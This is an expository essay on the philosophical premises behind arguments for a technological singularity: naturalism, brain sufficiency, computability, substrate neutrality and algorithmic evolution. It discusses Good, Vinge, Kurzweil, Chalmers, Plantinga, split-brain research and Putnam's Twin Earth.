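# The philosophical premises of the technological singularity: naturalism, substrate neutrality and evolution as an algorithm

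## What is a technological singularity, and what does the case for one assume?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical, rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one. Mathematicians and statisticians raised the possibility in the early decades of computing. Science fiction writers and inventors then popularized it, mostly outside universities, and philosophers gave it little detailed attention before about 2010. Supporters of the idea expect a singularity to come through artificial intelligence (AI), the enhancement of human brains, or both.

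The classic case for a technological singularity rests on five philosophical premises, as well as on the growth in computing power that forecasts often chart. The first, naturalism, is that the mind is part of nature and nothing outside the laws of nature drives it. The second, brain sufficiency, is that a mind needs only a brain. The third, computability, is that a computer can work out what a brain does. The fourth, substrate neutrality, is that the same process can run on a different material. The fifth, algorithmic evolution, is that evolution, which produced human intelligence, is a mindless procedure that engineers can copy or outdo. A person can accept some of these premises and reject others.

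### Three senses of the word

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject. The statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He argued that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow.

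Later authors mostly quote the fuller version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and that the machine would probably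 contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, apparently with ordinary progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence in a 1983 magazine article. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the event as a point where "our models must be discarded". He compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection does, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. He listed four routes: superhuman computers, large computer networks that "wake up" together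 with their users, very close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Judging mainly by the trend in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, starts from the pace of technology as a whole. In the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, according to which evolution, first biological and then technological, inherently speeds up. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand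 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He states explicitly that growth rates would remain finite and that the change would only appear to be a break in history, though it would look very convincing to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

These accounts overlap, and readers have often run them together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research institute on advanced AI that he had co-founded in 2000, pulled them apart into three schools:

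- **Intelligence explosion** (Good): minds improve the technology that makes minds, and the loop feeds itself.
- **Accelerating change** (Kurzweil): technological progress builds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the future.
- **Event horizon** (Vinge): once something more intelligent than humans exists, people can no longer predict what comes next.

The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 makes a detailed prediction about a world full of superhuman minds, and the strong event-horizon view rules out such predictions. That person also assumes that the curve will keep its shape after machines take over the designing, whereas a believer in a strong intelligence explosion expects it to steepen sharply. The difference still matters to how people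 use the term today. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way, but described it as one continuous exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. That is a claim about accelerating change, and it could be true without any explosion of the kind Good had in mind.

An intelligence explosion is also confused with a runaway increase in computing speed. If computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves computer programs, then each doubling halves the time the next one takes. The intervals of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years add up to four years, after which speed would in theory be infinite. In practice, physical limits would keep it finite. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who put the case for a singularity into premises and conclusions in *The Singularity* (2010), calls this a "speed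 explosion" and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. In Vinge's example, a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand subjective years might never reach a single human insight. Chalmers therefore takes Good's mechanism as the core sense of "singularity", whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, instead finds that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He adds that the superintelligence is a machine in some accounts and an enhanced human in others, and that people in the debate regularly confuse the two scenarios.

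A *singularitarian* is usually someone who expects a singularity and thinks that people should act to make it go well. Under Kurzweil's milder definition, it is anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a writer named Mark Plus coined the word, and Yudkowsky then adopted it for a movement and defined it "to involve activism".

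One philosophical objection, published in 2023, is that the concept of a singularity should be abandoned because it faces a trilemma. On this argument, a singularity in the literal sense is a point where a function has no finite value, as 1/x has none at x = 0, and such points occur in mathematics but probably never in nature. If the term is a metaphor for continuing exponential growth, it goes beyond the data, which fit equally well with an S-shaped curve that levels off. If it has neither sense, claims about a singularity are meaningless. The objection leaves open whether machines far more intelligent than people will arrive.

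### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers states his conclusion without using the disputed word. He writes *AI* for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, *AI+* for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
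2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is deliberately more cautious than the forecasts of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples could include a nuclear war, or a decision by people or machines that a singularity would be bad. The definition does not cover everything that could prevent a singularity. If it did, the conclusion would be true by definition.

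Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Someone who has reached human-level AI with a learning algorithm can presumably refine the algorithm or train it for longer. Ordinary human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. But Chalmers thinks copied brains would speed up the search for an extendible method, because researchers could run them on faster hardware, modify them and study them.

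The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Because AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, it can create an AI₂ that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ can then create AI₃, and so on. If δ is a ratio, the gains compound. At ten per cent per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The argument depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

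The five philosophical premises mainly support an earlier claim, that there will be AI at all. Chalmers gives two arguments for this claim. He does not sort their steps by philosophical premise, but it is fairly natural to do so.

### The emulation argument

The emulation argument, with the premise behind each step in brackets, is this:

1. The human brain is a machine. *(naturalism)*
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate that machine. *(computability)*
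3. If we emulate it, there will be AI. *(brain sufficiency, substrate neutrality)*
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Hearts and kidneys appear to fit this definition, and he sees no reason to make an exception of the brain. This argument applies naturalism to the brain. Naturalism can be a rule of method, that science explains things only by natural causes, or a claim about what exists, that there is nothing beyond the natural world.

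Philosophers often state the claim about existence more precisely using a relation called *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because the picture cannot change unless some pixel changes. The reverse does not hold, because two screens with different pixels can show the same picture. *Physicalism* is the view that everything, minds included, supervenes on the physical. If it is true, an exact physical duplicate of our world would contain the same thoughts and feelings as ours.

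The emulation argument does not require physicalism. Chalmers accepts it despite having some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, the view that conscious experience is something over and above the physical. The argument would be blocked by a stronger, Cartesian dualism, on which nonphysical processes influence the brain in ways nobody can copy or recreate. Chalmers finds little evidence for such processes, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

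The claim that we will be able to emulate the brain relies on the idea of an *algorithm*, a finite list of exact instructions, each simple enough to carry out without insight, as in long division. A task is computable if some algorithm performs it. Chalmers supports the claim by arguing that an algorithm can imitate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that imitating a machine's microphysics closely enough emulates the whole machine. He adds that our scientific understanding of biological machines keeps improving, with no limit in view.

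An ordinary *simulation* reproduces some of a system's properties or outputs, while an *emulation* also reproduces the internal causal steps that matter. For example, a new program that looks and plays like an old video game simulates the game, but a program that reproduces the workings of the old console, so that the original game runs on it, emulates the console. Chalmers uses "emulation" for a close simulation, one that models the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Because the match need only be approximate, an emulation could diverge from the person whose brain it models and still count as human-level AI.

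Several critics deny that a computer could do this. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus holds that human thought does not consist of applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that a singularity does not depend on computers in the ordinary sense. If the brain is a mechanical system that uses unusual processes, engineers may be able to build artificial systems that use them too, and the argument could continue in a modified form.

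The remaining claim, that an emulated brain would be AI, depends on brain sufficiency, because if part of what makes people intelligent lies outside the brain, a perfect copy of the brain alone would leave that part out. Physicalists can disagree about this, since someone may hold that minds are wholly physical and also that they depend on a body and its surroundings. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue devoted to replies to Chalmers, Awret (2012) describes the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen as taking a position of this kind, in which the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment.

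The claim also depends on substrate neutrality, the idea that a process depends on its organisation and not on the material that carries it out. Its best-known philosophical support is *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to distress, pulling away and a wish for it to stop. This definition does not include neurons, so if it is right, physically different systems could be in the same mental state, a possibility that philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

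Early forecasters tended to assume this. Vinge reports that participants in a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates and that algorithms are central to their existence. They argued about hardware, and their estimates of how far the largest computers fell short of a brain ranged from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion. Vinge also conceded that if Penrose or other critics of machine minds were right, the singularity might never come.

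### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument for AI is shorter. In the version he prefers, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles. *(naturalism, algorithmic evolution)*
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce AI before long. *(algorithmic evolution, substrate neutrality)*
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

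Proponents argue that human-level intelligence must be attainable because evolution produced it without intelligence or foresight. People have foresight, so they should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Calling evolution algorithmic means that it works by simple steps that require no understanding. Organisms reproduce with small variations, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the cycle repeats. If evolution involves nothing more than this, nothing obvious ties the procedure to DNA and living cells, and engineers could run it on a computer or find a more direct way to the same result.

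Chalmers includes the phrase "mechanically and without miracles" to make the possible objections explicit. Someone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck will reject the claim about what evolution did. Someone else could accept the claim but object that evolutionary history was too complex for anyone to repeat.

The evolutionary argument does not require anyone to copy a brain. Chalmers names artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as other possible routes to AI, and the first systems built in one of these ways might bear little resemblance to the human brain. The argument could therefore still hold if brains turned out to be too intricate to emulate.

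### Intelligence measured by behaviour

Both arguments leave a gap, which the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have pointed out. A machine that does everything a human can do might still understand nothing and feel nothing, and on their view it would then not follow that the machine has a mind or is intelligent.

Chalmers rejects the objection, but in his argument about the singularity he avoids it by stipulating that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He counts a system's physical outputs as behaviour, so a system that designs a better computer chip or proves a theorem has performed that intellectual task, whatever went on inside it. He chooses this measure because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The conclusion therefore matters even in this thin sense of intelligence.

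The stipulation also means that the premises assume less. An emulated brain counts as AI if its behaviour matches a human's closely enough, so substrate neutrality has to hold only for what the brain *does*. Chalmers's argument for AI++ doesn't depend on whether it also holds for what having a brain feels like.

Some researchers doubt that there is any single quantity called intelligence to measure. Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't need one. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. People must be able to create systems with more G than they have themselves. Some other capacity H that people care about must also rise when G rises far enough. His example of G is the ability to write programs, and his example of H is some specific kind of reasoning. If programs that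 write programs better than people do can produce still better ones, programming ability will explode and the reasoning will improve with it. Which other capacities would rise too is an open question in each case, though Chalmers suggests that scientific ability is a likelier candidate than happiness.

Consciousness becomes relevant again when the question is what would happen to people, rather than what machines would do. Chalmers also considers *uploading*, the transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Even if the resulting system would talk and reason in the same way, someone deciding whether to upload will want to know whether it would have any experience, and whether that experience would be their own.

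## What does methodological naturalism show about the mind?

*Methodological naturalism* is a rule of scientific method, while *metaphysical naturalism* is a claim about what exists. The emulation argument begins with a claim of the second kind, that the brain is a machine. A scientist can follow the methodological rule and still believe in immaterial souls, so the practice of science doesn't by itself show that the mind is natural. Philosophers have offered two further arguments that it is. One generalises from the past success of natural explanations, and the other reasons from what physicists and physiologists have learned about causes.

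### The rule and the claim

Wikipedia's *Naturalism (philosophy)* credits Paul de Vries of Wheaton College with coining the phrase "methodological naturalism" in 1983. Here it always means the rule about scientific explanation, though some philosophers use it for the view that philosophy and science are one kind of enquiry with similar methods.

Methodological naturalism is a rule about which explanations scientists should look for, and it does not imply that no others are true. If a court admits only written evidence, it will never hear from a witness, but someone may still have seen the crime. The philosopher Barbara Forrest accepts this in *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000), even though she defends both kinds of naturalism. She argues that a person would have to be omniscient to deduce from the method that nothing supernatural exists, because they would have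 to rule out every alternative.

### The argument from success

Forrest nevertheless argues that metaphysical naturalism is the only reasonable conclusion. Her case combines the success of methodological naturalism and the huge body of knowledge it has produced with the lack of any comparable method for finding out about the supernatural or conclusive evidence that it exists. She distinguishes what is free of contradiction from what could come about under known conditions. A winged horse involves no contradiction, but horses lack the genes for wings. Chickens do have an unexpressed gene for teeth, so a chicken with teeth is a real possibility. Forrest thinks nobody can state the conditions under which a supernatural being could exist, and she denies that one exists tentatively, as people deny that fairies exist.

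Scientists who follow methodological naturalism never report a supernatural cause, because they list whatever they can't explain as an unsolved problem. The absence of supernatural findings from their journals is therefore weaker evidence for naturalism than it seems. How often the search for natural causes has succeeded is better evidence, since it could have failed. For example, biologists once doubted that chemistry could account for heredity or digestion, but it did.

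Whether natural explanations will succeed for the mind as they have elsewhere depends on which part of the mind is being explained. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* separates the "easy" problems of explaining what consciousness does and how it is structured from the "hard" problem of explaining why there is any experience at all. Past successes explained structures and functions, so they give good reason to expect natural explanations of memory, planning and speech. They give much weaker reason to expect a natural explanation of experience if experience is something other than a function, but a forecast about intelligent machines depends only on the functions.

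Forrest also objects that if a nonphysical thing appeared only through its physical effects, people would detect the effects and never the thing. That seems too strong, because physicists infer electrons from their effects, as the philosopher Sidney Hook points out in a passage Forrest quotes with approval. People could infer a nonphysical mind in the same way, from events in nerve cells that no known force explains, so whether one exists is partly a question for physiology.

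### The causal argument

The second argument uses the physiological evidence. It runs:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental states have physical effects. A wish for a drink makes an arm reach for a glass.
3. These effects do not always have two independent causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So the mental causes are not separate from the physical ones.

Philosophers call the first step the *causal closure* of the physical. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), David Papineau traces how scientists came to accept it. The "mechanical philosophers" of the early seventeenth century held that bodies affect one another only by impact. Leibniz saw that this left no room for Descartes's immaterial mind to move a body. Newton's physics allowed forces that act without contact, and early Newtonians put mental and vital forces alongside gravity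 and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century physicists accepted the conservation of energy. This principle, often cited as a refutation of dualism, rules out only mental forces that arise spontaneously. A mental force that stored and released energy according to strict laws would still conserve it, and many people in the late nineteenth century believed in such "nervous energy". On Papineau's account, opinion turned against special mental forces because twentieth-century research on nerve cells and other tissues revealed no effects that ordinary physical forces could not explain.

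Causal closure is an empirical generalisation. Nobody has traced every cause through a whole working brain, so exceptions remain possible. A non-physical influence that made people intelligent would have to act whenever anyone planned or spoke, so it should be hard to miss. A tiny influence that the brain amplified would be easier to overlook.

Quantum mechanics does not by itself make it more likely that a nonphysical mind affects physical events. On the usual reading, no cause determines whether some physical events happen, but earlier physical conditions still determine their probabilities. To affect events, a nonphysical mind would have to change those probabilities, and indeterminism is no evidence that anything does.

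Some physicalists raise a subtler difficulty for closure. If a pigeon pecks at any red tile, the cause of its peck at a crimson tile seems to be that the tile is red, not its exact shade. Similarly, if I would have waved at a taxi even if a different brain state had underlain my wish for one, the cause of the wave seems to be the wish rather than the particular brain state. If so, a physical effect has a mental cause instead of a physical one, and closure as stated is false. Papineau suggests repairing the premise to say that physical laws and earlier physical conditions determine what the arm does, or at least its chances of doing it, whichever event we call the cause. That is enough for the argument to proceed.

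A critic can also reject the second step. *Epiphenomenalists* hold that physical events cause conscious experience but that experience has no physical effects. This implies that pain never makes anyone say "ouch", which is hard to accept. Others reject the third step and accept that every deliberate movement has two independent causes, each sufficient on its own, as when two bullets strike a target at once. Papineau objects to both views that there are no other examples of such arrangements in nature. His objection is a reason to prefer a simpler theory, but it does not refute either view.

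The conclusion can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, each type of mental state is identical with one type of physical state, so thinking about the square root of two is a certain pattern in neurons. On the loose reading, every such thought depends wholly on some physical state, but that state may differ between thinkers. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim and others object that the loose reading brings back the surplus of causes. Its defenders answer that a thought which supervenes on a brain state is nothing additional to it, so the two are not rival causes. The choice of reading matters for artificial intelligence because, if thinking were identical with something only neurons do, the causal argument would count against thinking machines. The argument shows that minds depend on something physical but leaves open which physical things they can depend on.

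Causal closure alone provides most of the support for a forecast about behaviour. If every movement of a person's hands and mouth has a sufficient physical cause, a system that reproduced the relevant physical causes would type the same proofs and speak the same sentences. This holds whether experience is physical, has no effects, or is a second cause of the same movements.

### O'Brien's short route to minds on computers

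According to a review on the blog Conscious Entities, an essay by the writer Mark O'Brien assumes that naturalism is true and that the laws of physics are computable. A computer could then simulate any physical process, including a brain, as precisely as one likes. O'Brien concludes that a computer could have a mind.

Disagreeable Me (2013), in *consciousness is not like photosynthesis*, sets out a similar argument in twelve steps. The first nine concern behaviour. Everything depends on computable physical laws and a brain is a physical object, so a computer could in principle simulate it, with a body and surroundings if necessary, and the simulation would behave as the brain does. The last three steps concern consciousness. Evolution required only something that processes information. If consciousness were separable from that processing, it would not have needed to evolve, so it is probably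 inseparable. One reader objected that evolution produces many side effects and that consciousness might be one of them. Disagreeable Me replied that the conclusion was meant to be only probable.

The short version leaves several assumptions unstated. Naturalism is a weaker claim than physicalism, because a nonphysical property that obeyed natural laws could count as natural, but a simulation of physics would not capture it. O'Brien's first premise therefore has to include closure, or something close to it, for the second to support the conclusion. The second premise is also disputed. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, believes that physics is computable, while Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff believe it is not.

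The step from simulating a mind to having one needs support too. The reviewer on Conscious Entities grants O'Brien that some things are still real when simulated. A simulated flight to Paris moves nobody, but the route it calculates is a real route. Consciousness may be more like the route than the flight, but to know that, we would have to know which properties of the brain matter for consciousness, and we don't. O'Brien answered in the comments that his simulation would represent every physical feature, so nobody would have to choose the relevant ones. This would make the simulation behave like the brain, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether representing a feature is as good as having it.

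Neither version yields a forecast. O'Brien wrote that he was sure nobody would ever build such a simulation in practice, and Disagreeable Me was agnostic about whether anyone would achieve AI. Chalmers's emulation argument adds a claim about what people will be able to do within centuries, and that claim needs separate evidence from neuroscience and computing.

### Dualists who accept the case

The causal argument is aimed at *interactive dualism*, the view that a nonphysical mind independently affects what the brain does. Few people defend this view today. Chalmers regards it as perhaps the most important remaining objection when intelligence is defined by behaviour, although he sees little evidence for it. He adds that even if consciousness helps produce behaviour, there is little reason to think we could not emulate its contribution.

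Interactive dualism, the view that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, rules out the singularity only if the mind's influence is both necessary for human-level performance and impossible to imitate or recreate. The "nervous energy" of the nineteenth century would not have met the second condition, because scientists can measure and model a force that follows strict laws. To meet it, the influence would have to be spontaneous or depend on something that people can neither describe nor build.

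In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers calls his position "naturalistic dualism". He holds that experience is a nonphysical part of nature and that laws connect it to physical processes. This view is compatible with a singularity. A standard argument for dualism even presupposes much of what the emulation argument needs. It relies on the idea of a *zombie*, a physical duplicate of a person that behaves in exactly the same way but has no experience. If such a being is possible, then designing a better computer does not require experience. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap for emulating a whole brain, similarly treat physicalism as a convenient but unnecessary assumption.

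Pruss (2025), in *Octopuses, aliens, squirrels and AI*, sketches an argument for dualism that also takes machine intelligence for granted. He starts from the claims that octopuses and squirrels are conscious, that technologically advanced aliens would be, and that current large language models are not. He argues that functionalism is the best way for a materialist to explain consciousness in such different bodies. But language models probably have more sophisticated general intelligence than squirrels, so functionalism would imply that they are conscious too. A functionalist could reply that consciousness depends on functions other than general intelligence, or that the models are conscious after all. Either way, the dispute is about which beings are conscious, and Pruss's argument depends on machines being fairly intelligent.

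### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga attacks metaphysical naturalism from another direction. Since the early 1990s he has argued that nobody can rationally believe both in naturalism and in evolution:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human minds are reliable is low, or nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who believes in both and sees this has a reason to stop trusting their own mind.
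3. That person then has a reason to doubt everything they believe, including naturalism and evolution.

The argument for the first step is that natural selection rewards behaviour, and a false belief can produce useful behaviour. Plantinga imagines an early human who wants to stroke a tiger and believes the best way to do so is to run away from it. He survives as well as someone who fears tigers. Plantinga thinks theists escape the problem because they can suppose that God intended people to have reliable minds.

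The main reply is that such lucky errors do not generalise. The man who runs from tigers in order to stroke them also has to find water, keep his children safe and hunt with his neighbours. He would need a different lucky mistake for each task, whereas a roughly accurate picture of the world would help with all of them. O'Brien, in the comments on Conscious Entities, describes beliefs as models that help a creature find its way around, and notes that an animal which mistakes a tiger in the bush for a rabbit may die. On this account, a belief is about tigers partly because tigers cause it, so beliefs cannot easily be unrelated to the believer's surroundings.

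The reply is convincing for beliefs about tigers and water. It is less convincing for metaphysical beliefs such as naturalism, because mistakes in metaphysics have rarely been fatal. Naturalists can answer that people have extended their reliable everyday abilities with instruments, mathematics and mutual criticism, and that naturalism rests on the results. Plantinga's supporters would say that this answer already assumes those abilities are reliable, but every argument, including their own, makes the same assumption.

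Even if Plantinga is right, he has not shown that anything nonphysical happens in the brain. Someone could believe that God guided evolution and also that every brain works entirely according to physical laws. That person could accept the emulation argument but not the evolutionary argument, which requires evolution to have produced intelligence without miracles.

### Does talk of information bring back the supernatural?

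Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, make the theological criticism that some enthusiasts for the singularity are naturalists in name only. They direct it at *transhumanists*, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Transhumanists such as Max More and Russell Blackford explicitly reject the supernatural. Yet Burdett and Leung argue that proposals for uploading treat information as what makes someone the person they are, and the body as a husk. They compare this to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that spoke of divine sparks trapped in matter. In their comparison, the realm of pure information corresponds to heaven, a place free of decay that people enter by leaving their bodies.

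Some of the evidence is religious language and imagery. Kurzweil has called evolution a spiritual process that makes people "more godlike", and one popular image replaces the human hand in Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot's. These examples show that transhumanists share some of the hopes of religious believers, but not that they believe in a second realm.

The argument about uploading is more serious, but it does not fit what uploading involves. An uploaded mind would run on hardware powered by electricity, and would stop if the power failed. Copying a file from one disk to another is a physical process throughout. Substrate neutrality means that a process could run on any of several materials, but it would still need one of them. Burdett and Leung concede that information counts as supernatural only if "natural" means "material" or "scientific", and they favour a wider sense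 of nature that includes it.

Their criticism does apply to anyone who holds that information is more fundamental than matter, as the physicist John Wheeler did with the slogan "it from bit". The success of computing does not establish that metaphysical doctrine. The criticism also applies to people who assume without argument that a person *is* a pattern and so survives in any copy of it. The emulation argument needs neither assumption, because a working copy of a brain could design machines whether or not the person had survived the copying.

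## Is the brain all there is to the mind?

People who say that the brain is all there is to the mind may mean any of three things:

- **The no-soul claim:** nothing nonphysical does any of a person's thinking.
- **The skull claim:** what happens inside the skull fixes everything about a person's mind, so two people with exactly similar brains would have exactly similar thoughts and feelings, wherever they were.
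- **The copying claim:** an engineer who wanted to reproduce a mind would have to copy only the brain.

Strictly speaking, brain sufficiency is the skull claim. Someone can deny that souls exist and still think that a mind depends on a whole body. They could also accept the skull claim but reject the copying claim, because a brain without a body might not work at all. The copying claim could be true and the skull claim false if a person's surroundings affect what their thoughts are about but not what they do.

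### How the mind depends on the brain

Brain damage can remove one ability and spare others, as when a stroke takes away speech but leaves the patient able to recognise faces. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, quoted in Thompson and Cosmelli's *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), points out that damage to the brain area representing a part of the body removes the experience of that part. Conversely, people who have lost a limb may still feel pain in it. General anaesthetics act on the brain and temporarily remove consciousness. Research on anaesthesia and coma indicates that the thalamus and brain stem, which lie beneath the cortex, are crucial to being conscious at all.

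Surgeons can also produce experiences by applying electric currents to the brains of awake patients. The currents have made patients see flashes, hear voices, or feel that they were falling or had left their bodies, according to the review *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* (2023). In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres in 63 patients. About 16 per cent of the sites produced a sensation or movement in a particular part of the body. About 13 per cent produced something more complex, such as a sense of floating in space, or foreboding mixed with a determination to face whatever was coming. Most sites produced nothing that the patients could report, even when they were only millimetres from sites that did. The researchers discarded effects that did not recur, did not get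 stronger with more current, or also appeared in sham trials.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives what lies on the opposite side of the point where the eyes are looking. In most people, the left half also controls speech. In a classic demonstration, a patient with a complete cut is shown the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never combines the two words into "hot dog".

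*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. Most tasks had an uncrossed version, which one half of the brain could do alone, and a crossed version, in which one half received the stimulus and the other had to respond. In one task the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand (uncrossed) or the matching place on the other hand (crossed). Guessing would have been right 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

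| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the experimenter put an object in TJ's left hand, she said she felt nothing, though she could show with that hand exactly where someone had touched it. She could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

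The researchers had expected BT to pass only the visual tests, because his remaining fibres mainly connect visual areas, but he passed all of them. The sample is small, and the experimenters stopped some tasks early when patients struggled. BT had also had about six years to recover, compared with six months to three years for the others, so his brain may have had more time to form new routes for the information. Brain scans fit the behaviour. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found widespread disruption of the networks linking the two halves only in patients with complete cuts.

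After surgeons cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, people can no longer name a spoon in their left hand. Anyone who thinks that an immaterial soul gathers what both halves perceive has to explain why. A dualist can answer that the soul needs the fibres to speak, as a pianist needs strings to play. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by researchers in the field, reports a consensus that there is not yet enough evidence to decide whether such patients have one stream of consciousness or two.

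### Dependence and sufficiency

Evidence that the mind depends on the brain does not show that the brain alone is enough for a mind. Fire depends on oxygen, and changing the oxygen supply changes the flames, but oxygen alone does not burn. Strokes, drugs, electrical currents and surgery all change the brain while the rest of the body and its surroundings stay in place. To test whether the brain is sufficient, researchers would have to keep one working normally and remove everything else, which nobody has done. Phantom limbs come slightly closer to such a test, because people can still feel an arm after losing it, but they still have the rest of their body.

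Experiments on particular experiences face a similar difficulty. Researchers typically compare a person's brain activity when they are aware of a face with their brain activity when they are aware of a house. This can isolate the activity that accounts for the difference between the two experiences. But the person is awake throughout, so that activity might be enough to produce the experience only in a brain that is already conscious, inside a body that keeps it alive.

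The mind's dependence on the brain does not exclude dualism. The philosopher William Hasker, whose view Shores describes in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), thinks that the brain generates the mind as a magnet generates a magnetic field. The field exists only because of how the iron is arranged, yet it is distinct from the magnet, extends beyond it and acts back on it. On this view, if surgeons moved a brain to a new body, the mind would go with it. Hasker and a physicalist would therefore expect lesions and drugs to have much the same effects on the mind.

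### Twin Earth and the content of thought

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) challenged the skull claim with a thought experiment in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth called Oscar and his exact double on Twin Earth both talk about "water". Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. Nothing in their heads accounts for the difference, so what is in a speaker's head does not determine what their words refer to.

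Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar could not really have an exact double on a planet without any. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, as other English speakers do. On a planet where people had swapped the two words, his double would use "elm" to refer to beeches.

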